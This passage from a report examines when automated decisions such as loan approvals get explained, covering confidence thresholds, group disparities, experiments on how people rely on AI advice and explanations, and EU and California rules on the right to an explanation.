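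The score can also mislead when an application merges options. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to "approve", 0.30 to "refuse" and 0.30 to "refer to a person", and the application treats the last two as "don't approve". That answer has a probability of 0.60, but the software reports a confidence of 0.10, which it calculated before the application merged the options. In the one test where Delaunay merged options, this made the score worse at ranking errors than the merged probability for all seven models.

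The larger models' probabilities were fairly reliable. In one test, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and some pairs are traps for models that rely on shared words. For example, "If the clerk resigned, the manager was pleased" contains the words "the clerk resigned" but doesn't imply that the clerk resigned. The five models with at least 3 billion parameters had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 3 to 9 percentage points. The two smaller models had gaps of 18 to 19 points and got only 16 and 21 percent of traps like this one right. Rescaling the probabilities reduced one small model's gap from 19 points to 4, but rescaling does little to change how the cases rank by confidence, so a rule that explained the least confident tenth would still select almost the same ones.

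Confident errors can also come from the wording of a question. When Delaunay asked whether patients required "immediate care", several models answered yes for every urgent but stable patient. The answer key counted only patients who needed resuscitation as requiring it. Stating this criterion in the question raised one model's accuracy from 67 to 89 percent.

The five fastest models took 23 to 141 milliseconds per prediction, but a SHAP explanation based on 512 altered inputs took 13 to 54 seconds. At those speeds, the lender could decide 100,000 applications in under four hours, while explaining them all one at a time would take between 15 and 62 days. Explaining 5 percent of them would take from 18 hours to about three days. The confidence score needs no extra model runs, so using it to choose which decisions to explain adds almost no time.

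Delaunay's results suggest that the lender would get poor explanations of its confident decisions from a quicker method that removes one word at a time and records how much the probability falls. One invented patient had a drooping face and slurred speech, and the model gave a probability of 0.987 that the case was immediate. Either symptom alone was enough for that prediction, so removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01, and the method listed "glasses" among the five most important words. SHAP, which removes words in combination, ranked "slurred" first.

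Delaunay also planted rules under which any one of two or three code words triggered a decision. Removing single words identified the code words with about 65 percent precision, compared with 97 to 99 percent for SHAP. These were small tests on artificial cases, and all the timings come from one graphics card.

### Who falls on each side of a threshold

Confident errors are more common for some groups of people than for others. The early evidence comes from classifiers that make no decision when their confidence is below a threshold. The decisions they do make are the same ones that would go unexplained if a system explained only its uncertain decisions.

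In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five image and text datasets to test models that abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold always improved average accuracy but helped the group with the lowest accuracy least. On a test of sentence pairs, keeping only the most confident half of the decisions raised accuracy from 77 to 95 percent for the second-worst group, but only from 65 to 75 percent for the worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

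Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, the model's confidence counted as positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose a lender explains only decisions with confidence below 1, and the margins in each of three groups of applicants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | Average margin | Share wrong, all decisions | Share wrong, unexplained decisions |
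|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 7% | 1% |
| B | 0.5 | 31% | 18% |
| C | −0.25 | 60% | 68% |

The unexplained decisions are safer than average for groups A and B but worse than average for group C, because the model is usually wrong about C's applicants and most often wrong when it is confident. Jones and colleagues proved that for curves like these, a group's accuracy over all its decisions determines whether a higher threshold helps or hurts it. A group can easily be in C's position when the model relies on a shortcut. One of their examples is a model that learns to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays by relying on chest tubes, which doctors use to treat the condition. Such a model can miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been treated yet.

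Training the models to be about equally accurate for every group largely solved the problem, and higher thresholds then helped every group. But this training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, which a lender may not know.

*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) used records of 811 patients, of whom 265 had cancer. The study's model was wrong about 94 patients, and 67 of those errors were outside the least confident tenth of its predictions. A rule that explained only that tenth would therefore leave 71 percent of the errors unexplained.

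Nazarov and colleagues also fixed a threshold on separate patients and applied it to new ones. It classed 17 percent of the cancers as uncertain, compared with 6 percent of the benign cases. Explaining only uncertain cases would therefore favour patients with cancer, which seems right, while explaining only certain ones would leave them without an explanation more often. But the model also called 46 of the cancers benign with enough confidence to count as certain, and a rule of explaining only uncertain cases would leave all 46 unexplained. Each patient had two images, so the researchers tried adding the disagreement between the two scores as a second sign of error, but it made little difference. Like the variance of an ensemble, this disagreement has to be small when the average score is close to 0 or 1, which is where the most confident errors are.

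The measure of confidence also affects which groups a threshold selects. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image models on birds pictured against land or water, including water birds on land. They set the threshold to accept about 80 percent of the pictures. When they measured confidence as the gap between the model's top two scores, the acceptance rate for the worst-off group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using only the top score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among accepted pictures by about 2 points.

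The same change was a poor choice on a second dataset, which shows everyday objects in six settings. The shortfall changed little for one model and fell by 3 to 4 points for the others, while the error rate in the worst setting rose by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also proved that groups have equal acceptance rates at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. A random score would meet that condition, so they checked whether the top score did better than adding noise to the gap, and found that it did not for one model on the second dataset.

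Thresholds sometimes affect groups about equally. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict pupils' answers and abstain on about a fifth of them. It reports abstention rates of 19–22 percent for every gender group, but the rate rose with age, from 15–18 percent for younger pupils to 22–29 percent for older ones.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups with sparse or noisy credit histories are likely to get more uncertain predictions. It illustrates this with a hypothetical lender and has no new measurements. If this is right, explaining only uncertain decisions would give these applicants more explanations, and explaining only certain decisions would give them fewer. The reverse could happen if the model were overconfident about them. Good average calibration would not rule that out, since *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites medical research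 in which abstention harmed patients with under-represented conditions even though the overall calibration error looked small.

### Whether explanations are equally good for every group

People on the same side of a threshold may still get explanations of different quality. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes research on healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. If the same were true of the lender's applicants, a rule that gives explanations only when the model is certain might leave minority applicants with fewer and worse explanations.

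*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests the effect of gender with pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". The explanations for the two versions differed in how faithful, stable and complex they were. Differences in people's circumstances can't account for these gaps, because the sentences are otherwise identical.

*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) found a more reassuring result. Heat maps from models that screen for diabetic eye disease were similar across five ethnic groups, even though the models' accuracy varied more. However, the comparison included only correctly classified images, so it doesn't show whether the heat maps are also similar for errors, where a reviewer most needs a good explanation.

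Language models that turn feature scores into written explanations can add further disparities between groups. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), factual mistakes in these explanations came from particular feature values that were more common in some groups. Differences in tone and in which features were mentioned came mainly from the protected trait itself. A lender could remove these differences by not giving the trait to the language model, but this would not correct the factual mistakes.

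### Different explanations for different cases

A lender doesn't have to choose between a full explanation and none. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, propose three tiers for a bank that screens 4.2 million card payments a day, each within 200 milliseconds:

- Every payment gets a SHAP explanation, which the bank stores.
- Blocked payments get a counterfactual if the cardholder disputes the decision or an analyst reviews it. Mestre and colleagues expect this to apply to 2 to 5 percent of them.
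- Once a week, the bank fits a simple decision tree that imitates the whole model, and auditors read its rules.

The first tier's timing is plausible. Mestre and colleagues allow up to 50 milliseconds per SHAP explanation with an XGBoost model, and Tolay measured 3.3 milliseconds for a single record with one of similar size. The design would be much harder to run with a model that has no fast explanation method.

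The design also stores explanations of confident errors. At the accuracy Mestre and colleagues assume, the bank would miss about 570 frauds a day, and an analyst could look up the explanation for each once the cardholder reported the fraud. Until then, probably nobody would read it among 4.2 million others. The counterfactuals don't help with missed frauds, because the bank produces them only for payments it has blocked or sent for review. The weekly rules cover all kinds of decision, but a simple tree could easily leave out a pattern that affects one payment in 7,400.

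Nobody has tested the design on a working system. Mestre and colleagues describe a "representative" bank, but they collected no new data and ran no user study. They scored each explanation method from 1 to 5 on qualities such as auditability and efficiency, based on earlier literature and their own judgement, and combined the scores using weights they also chose. SHAP ranked best relative to the resources it needs, with 15.3 points against 11.5 for counterfactuals. They had scored SHAP's efficiency at 4 and that of counterfactuals at 3, and the two methods would have tied if both had scored 3. The ranking resembles the one from their earlier study of staff turnover, but this adds little evidence because both studies used the same formulas and largely the same scores.

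## Experiments with people who see explanations only sometimes

An explanation helps someone catch a mistake only if they read it and notice what is wrong. In several experiments, explanations made participants more willing to accept an AI's advice without helping them recognise when it was wrong. In one experiment where participants had to ask for more information about the advice, they asked in only a fifth of the cases where the advice was wrong.

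Most participants were members of the public who did short tasks online for a small payment. They had less training than a loan officer and much less at stake, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a lender.

### Help shown only on request

Some on-demand systems hide both the AI's advice and the explanation until someone asks, while others show the advice and hide only the information behind it. A lender that explained decisions on demand would normally show its loan officers every decision and hide only the explanations.

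In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw neither until they clicked a button, waited 30 seconds, or made their own choice. The researchers call these three delays "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think before seeing the advice.

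| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Advice and explanation delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the advice reduced overreliance, which means following wrong advice. Participants with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The last column pools the three delays, which did not differ significantly, so it doesn't show how well the button alone worked. Buçinca and colleagues also don't report how often people clicked it, so some of the benefit may have come from people who never saw the wrong suggestion.

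The benefit differed between participants too. Buçinca and colleagues split them by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. An answer was fully correct only if it included both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, delaying its advice raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent in the higher-scoring half. In the other half the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Participants also tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the designs they trusted and liked most, so a lender can't rely on staff satisfaction to choose between designs.

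Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) did count requests in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In their first experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly. For half of the pairs its answer appeared immediately, and for the other half participants had to press a key to see it. The experiment included no explanations, so these requests were for the AI's answer itself.

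Participants asked for the AI's advice on 26.5 percent of the pairs where they had the choice. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw the advice. When the AI was right, they were most accurate on pairs where they had asked for its advice, and when it was wrong, they were most accurate on pairs where they had not asked. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for advice when they are undecided and then tend to follow it.

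Their second experiment is closer to explanation on demand. All 77 participants saw the AI's answer for every pair. For half of the pairs, they had to press a key to see the AI's similarity rating for the two faces, given as a percentage. They asked for it in 12.6 percent of cases overall, 12.0 percent when the AI was right and 19.9 percent when it was wrong.

People were therefore somewhat better than chance at choosing which advice to look into, but they left the rating closed for four out of five wrong answers. The lender's model in the earlier example made 2,450 errors in 100,000 decisions. If staff asked for explanations at the rates in this experiment, they would open about 12,200, only about 490 of them for errors. An uncertainty rule can also miss most errors, as it would have in Nazarov and colleagues' ultrasound data, but the tasks are too different to show which approach is better.

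Participants who asked for the rating agreed with the AI less often, which Kokje and colleagues take as a sign that they were already sceptical. They were also less accurate on those pairs when the AI was right. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the rating misled them.

Whether people ask for an explanation may also depend on their confidence. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used data about job applicants to compare four kinds of on-demand explanation. These described the model's reasoning, its training data, or both. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance. Participants who asked for help were less confident in their decisions, and those who scored higher on one measure of curiosity were more confident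 and asked less often.

Cau and Spano suggest that asking for help may undermine people's confidence. It could equally be that unsure people ask for help more often, which would fit the face-matching results. Cau and Spano describe these as requests for AI assistance as well as explanations, so their findings may not apply to a system that always shows its advice.

If people ask for explanations mainly when they are unsure, an on-demand system has much the same gap as an explain-when-uncertain rule. A loan officer who confidently agrees with a wrong decision has no reason to open the explanation. The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues suggests how common such shared mistakes can be. In one condition, the 86 participants first judged each pair alone and then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. In 26 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong, the participant had made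 the same mistake and so saw no advice. A lender that showed explanations only when a loan officer disagreed with the model would miss shared errors in the same way.

People sometimes ask far more often than this. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight factual claims with an AI's help. Everyone could see the AI's verdict and how certain it was. Two groups also saw a written explanation, while a third group saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. Only the two evidence documents behind each verdict were hidden, and participants could open them with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim they checked, and only three never opened any.

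Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28 percent of the time. Here the documents opened on the same screen, and participants had up to five minutes per claim. They also had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which encourages checking. A lender that wants staff to use on-demand explanations could similarly put them one click away and allow time to read them.

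Some participants also seem to have relied on the explanation instead of checking all the evidence. In the group without a written explanation, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had one. If staff at the lender treated an explanation as a summary of the applicant's file, they might open the file less often and miss errors in it.

### Explanations that change with the model's confidence

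*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested the adaptive system that always explains the model's first choice and also explains the runner-up when confidence is low. The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, getting 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions right.

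For the reviews, the threshold was the model's median confidence, about 89 percent, so the less confident half of the 50 reviews got the two-sided explanation. This should have favoured the adaptive system, because seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews were in that half.

Even so, adaptive explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate than showing them only the AI's confidence. With the confidence score alone, participants judged 89 percent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84 percent for the AI alone and 82 percent for people alone. When participants also saw an explanation of the AI's first choice, they judged 88 percent correctly. Explanations written by a person instead of generated by LIME did not significantly improve accuracy either, so poor explanation quality is unlikely to be the only reason for the lack of improvement.

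As intended, the adaptive explanations led participants to agree with the AI less often when it was unsure. But the AI had judged 18 of the 25 less confident reviews correctly, so a participant who became more sceptical of all 25 would reject good advice as well as bad. The warning would have helped only if participants could also tell which seven of the AI's judgements were wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues tried a simpler trigger in one version of their meal task. The AI always explained its suggestion but showed its confidence only when that confidence was low. These participants did no better than those who never saw a confidence figure, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

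Explaining why the model was uncertain did not clearly help either. In the study by Warren and colleagues, one group saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two evidence documents. Across all groups, participants used the AI's verdict 47 percent of the time when its certainty was low and 63 percent when it was high. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, and some people found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. This weakens the case for explaining a model's uncertainty in place of its decision, although an applicant might still value knowing what made the model uncertain.

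A trigger based on the model's uncertainty also doesn't account for the person's uncertainty. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) varied both in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*. They asked 659 people to identify handwritten digits and 665 to judge the sentiment of reviews, using some cases that people find hard and some where the AI had high epistemic uncertainty. Participants relied mainly on the digit or review itself, and how hard the case was for people significantly affected their decisions.

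One group saw inductive explanations, which support reasoning from examples. These were the most persuasive and led people to follow the AI even when it was wrong. The effects of the other two styles depended on the task and on how uncertain the AI was, so Cau and colleagues did not identify a style that a lender could safely switch to whenever its model's prediction is uncertain.

None of these experiments used a threshold to decide whether someone got an explanation at all. They show that changing an explanation when the model is unsure has limited benefits, but they test the explain-when-uncertain and explain-when-certain rules only indirectly.

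### Partial explanations

A system can also give part of an explanation and leave the person to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants always saw the AI's suggestion, which came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

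Partial explanations, which left something out to encourage thought, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better still. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

This is the clearest case here of explanations helping people catch errors, perhaps because of the tasks. Someone who doubts a suggested path can add up the lengths and compare the total with another path's, and an explanation can make that check easier. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) draw on Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are most useful when they let people confirm or reject an answer. A feature attribution for a loan rarely does this. A loan officer who learns that income lowered an applicant's score by 0.25 still can't tell whether the applicant would repay.

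### What people lose when there is no explanation

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

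Explanations still improved accuracy by about three percentage points, because the AI was better at the task than the participants. Someone who always followed it would have been right 75 percent of the time, while the best-performing group was right 67 percent of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore tend to raise their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice. Mishra and colleagues point out that following the AI more often could reduce accuracy if the people were more reliable than the AI.

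Suppose the lender's loan officers review the 5,000 most uncertain decisions, of which 1,500 are wrong, and respond as these participants did. Without explanations, they would overturn 600 of the wrong decisions. With explanations, they would overturn about 566 and accept about 165 more of the correct ones. Explanations would help the lender make more correct decisions overall, but not catch more of the model's errors.

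This affects the earlier rule that an explanation is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *H* exceeds its cost. The examples for that rule set *r*, the chance that an explanation exposes an error, at up to 30 percent. If someone reviews the case anyway, *r* should include only errors they would have missed without the explanation. In the used-car experiment, that makes *r* about zero. An explanation could still be worthwhile if it helps people accept correct decisions, but the formula omits that benefit.

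*Show me the evidence* also found that explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts when they could check the AI's sources. Participants accepted them 36 percent of the time without a written explanation, 39 percent with an explanation of the verdict and 32 percent with an explanation of the uncertainty. Those without an explanation opened more of the sources, which may have made up for not having one. A lender with little computing time to spare might therefore help its reviewers more by showing them the credit report than by running SHAP.

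Other experiments found that explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. A language model gave its prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly.

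Participants followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The most persuasive explanations increased reliance less, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. A further analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. If so, a neutral tone does not stop people from following the model when it is wrong. Marusich and colleagues had not planned that analysis, however, so it is weaker evidence than the overall increase.

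In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision and could then change it after seeing the AI's advice. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart of the features that mattered multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9, and a text description multiplied them by 6.5. Prior familiarity with AI reduced the effect of the text. Participants who switched did not necessarily make better decisions, and a persuasive explanation of bad advice could do harm.

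Information that looks reassuring can have the same effect. Some participants in the used-car experiment also saw two assessments from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

| | Accepted correct advice: assessments hidden | Accepted correct advice: assessments shown | Rejected wrong advice: assessments hidden | Rejected wrong advice: assessments shown |
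|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as proof, although it did not indicate whether the advice was right. Disagreement had almost no effect on them. The researchers suggest, among other things, showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, a form of selective explanation meant to avoid false reassurance. This would have prevented the drop from 37.5 to 25.0 percent, but seeing a conflict did not help participants reject more wrong advice.

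These results give a lender some reason not to explain the model's most confident decisions to the staff checking them. If the model has refused someone because of their postcode, a fluent explanation that mentions income and debts could make a reviewer less likely to question the refusal. The reviewer might do better with the file alone. But full explanations helped people reject wrong suggestions in the path and spelling tasks, so a lender should test the effect on its own staff before withholding them.

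The worry about unexplained decisions is therefore smaller for a reviewer who examines every case anyway. Participants in these experiments had to make a decision about every case they saw, but in many systems, as in Tolay's network-security example, an explanation or alert is what brings a case to someone's attention. If the lender's staff review only explained decisions, nobody examines the 950 confident errors. Reviewers who rejected wrong decisions 40 percent of the time, as the used-car participants did without explanations, could have caught 380 of them. The lender could restore this lost review by sending staff a sample of unexplained decisions.

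Auditors also use explanations for a different purpose, which is to find patterns across many decisions. The participants had to decide whether one piece of advice was right. One explanation that mentions the word "Posting" might not change anyone's mind about a message, but fifty such explanations would expose the classifier's shortcut. None of these experiments asked people to find that kind of fault, so they provide no evidence that an auditor could manage without explanations.

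A person affected by a decision uses an explanation differently from a reviewer, who is choosing whether to follow the model's advice. A refused applicant may want to know what to change before applying again or whether there are grounds for a complaint. The applicant also knows things that a reviewer doesn't. If the explanation lists three missed payments as the reason for refusal, an applicant who has never missed one can tell that the lender has used someone else's credit report, while a loan officer would probably find the same explanation convincing.

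## Laws that give an explanation to those who ask

Three European Union laws let people demand an explanation of an automated decision about them, and California adds a similar right in 2027. Under all four, a lender can wait for a request before it computes an explanation. But it can't choose which decisions to explain, so it has to be able to explain almost any of its 100,000 decisions later. Other laws require reasons for every refusal, whether or not anyone asks.

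### The right in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision, and have a human step in.

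Article 15(1)(h) gives the same people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This right doesn't depend on the outcome, so an applicant whom the lender approved at a high interest rate could ask too.

Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the view that no such right existed with the reply of Selbst and Powles (2017), who argued that the GDPR's rights together required explanation in practice.

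The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since answered the main questions in two rulings about credit scores. The first, in December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. Agencies only supply the score and lenders make the formal decision, so it was unclear whether Article 22 applied to the agency. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling did not settle how much the agency has to explain.

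### What the Court requires

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a customer, known as CK, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

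The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used and how, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't know what led to it.

Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

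The words "actually applied" also rule out giving people a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain the difference. A lender that explained a substitute model instead of the one it used would break this rule, though an applicant would struggle to prove it.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed checking the explanation by giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, two people with the same permitted features but different outcomes. The CJEU did not give her a right to see all of this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the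 data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. An authority is therefore better placed than an applicant to catch a dishonest explanation. The Court also ruled out Austria's general exemption for trade secrets, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

Some national courts had asked for much less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes Dutch and Austrian rulings that required companies to disclose only the weight each factor carries across all cases. If that were enough, the lender could send everyone the same description of its model without computing any individual explanations. But a model that usually gives income the most weight may have refused a particular applicant because of their credit history. The CJEU's ruling covers the result in the person's own case as well as how the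 system works, so a general description is unlikely to be enough.

### Whether the reform of EU data law changes this

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text discussed by the Council, which represents the member states, no longer appeared to include the change.

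The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Parliament still had no position a few days later. The two have to agree before anything becomes law, so Article 22 remains as it was, although the proposed change could return in the negotiations.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page sets these conditions:

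- **Who can ask:** anyone subject to a decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, if they consider the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.
- **Whom they ask:** the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system to make the decision. The company that built the system doesn't owe them an explanation.
- **Which systems:** the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and migration.
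- **What they receive:** "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act only requires that the decision be based on the system's output, so an employer whose staff read a model's ranking and then choose whom to interview could owe an explanation even if the GDPR right did not apply. But explaining a system's "role" may require less than explaining how it handled someone's data. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, which examines GDPR cases from across the EU, argues that the disputes in those cases also raise important questions about how to interpret the AI Act's right.

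Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right, or where other EU or national laws make an exception.

It is less clear whether people can use the right yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending regulation postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says the delay is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Service Desk's updated text marks no change to it, so the right seems to have applied since 2 August 2026.

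A company could dispute this by arguing that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are themselves in Chapter III. An individual could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that giving companies more time to meet technical standards is no reason to delay an individual's right. White & Case do not discuss Article 86, and a court will probably have to settle the question.

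Even if the right applies now, the delay makes it harder to use. Chapter III will require developers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output. Until December 2027, an employer that bought a hiring system could owe a rejected candidate an explanation but be unable to demand that information from the developer under the Act.

### Consumer credit and California

The most relevant law for an ordinary consumer loan is now the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Under Article 18(8), consumers can request human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their personal data. That intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on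 the decision. Consumers can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

Górski points out that the directive's duty to explain applies when automated processing is only "involved", a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". A lender can't avoid the duty by having a loan officer make the final decision. Górski also concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides the right to an explanation. That conclusion may be too broad, since the directive doesn't cover mortgages, and a mortgage applicant refused by a loan officer who relied on a model might still need Article 86.

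California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses already using such technology. On request, a business must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. California's privacy law also exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which excludes much ordinary consumer lending.

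| Law | When it applies | What the company has to explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision is based on a listed high-risk system and the person considers its impact adverse | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably 2 August 2026 |
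| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | 20 November 2026 |
| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | How the technology processed the person's data and how the business used the output | 1 January 2027 |

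### What a lender has to keep

Explaining decisions only on request can save a lot of computation. If 3 percent of the lender's 100,000 applicants ask, it needs 3,000 explanations, which would take 15 million model runs instead of 500 million. The lender also has time to produce them, since the GDPR normally allows a month to respond.

The lender can do this only if it can reconstruct the decision. Suppose it refuses an applicant in March and retrains its model in April, and the applicant asks for an explanation in May. The April model might approve the same application. An explanation of that model would not describe the procedure "actually applied" and could leave the applicant wondering why they were refused.

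The lender therefore needs to keep the applicant's data exactly as the model received them, including any figures calculated from the original application. It also needs to keep the model version, the code that prepared the data, and the approval threshold at the time. For SHAP or LIME, it should also keep the method's settings, such as the number of runs, the typical values used to fill gaps, and the random seed. Without the seed, two requests about the same decision could produce different explanations, and the applicant might suspect the lender of choosing between them.

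The applicants' data take up little space. With 40 numbers per application at 8 bytes each, all 100,000 applications would fit in 32 megabytes. Old models take up more space, but a lender that retrains monthly adds only twelve a year. A model that another company hosts is a bigger problem, because that company may update or withdraw it. The lender would need either a contract that guarantees access to old versions or to compute the explanations while the model was still available.

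None of these laws sets a single period for which a lender must be able to reconstruct a decision. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, which limits how long a lender can keep the records it would need. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but that duty is in Chapter III and so starts only in December 2027. The logs also need not contain everything required to rerun a model. A sensible minimum would be to keep the records for as long as an applicant can still challenge the decision.

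Reusing stored explanations, as Singh and Roy's system does, is riskier in lending than in a factory, because an explanation computed for a similar applicant doesn't describe how the lender used this applicant's data. The lender could use it as a first draft but would have to check it against the actual decision before sending it.

### Uncertainty as a reason to refuse

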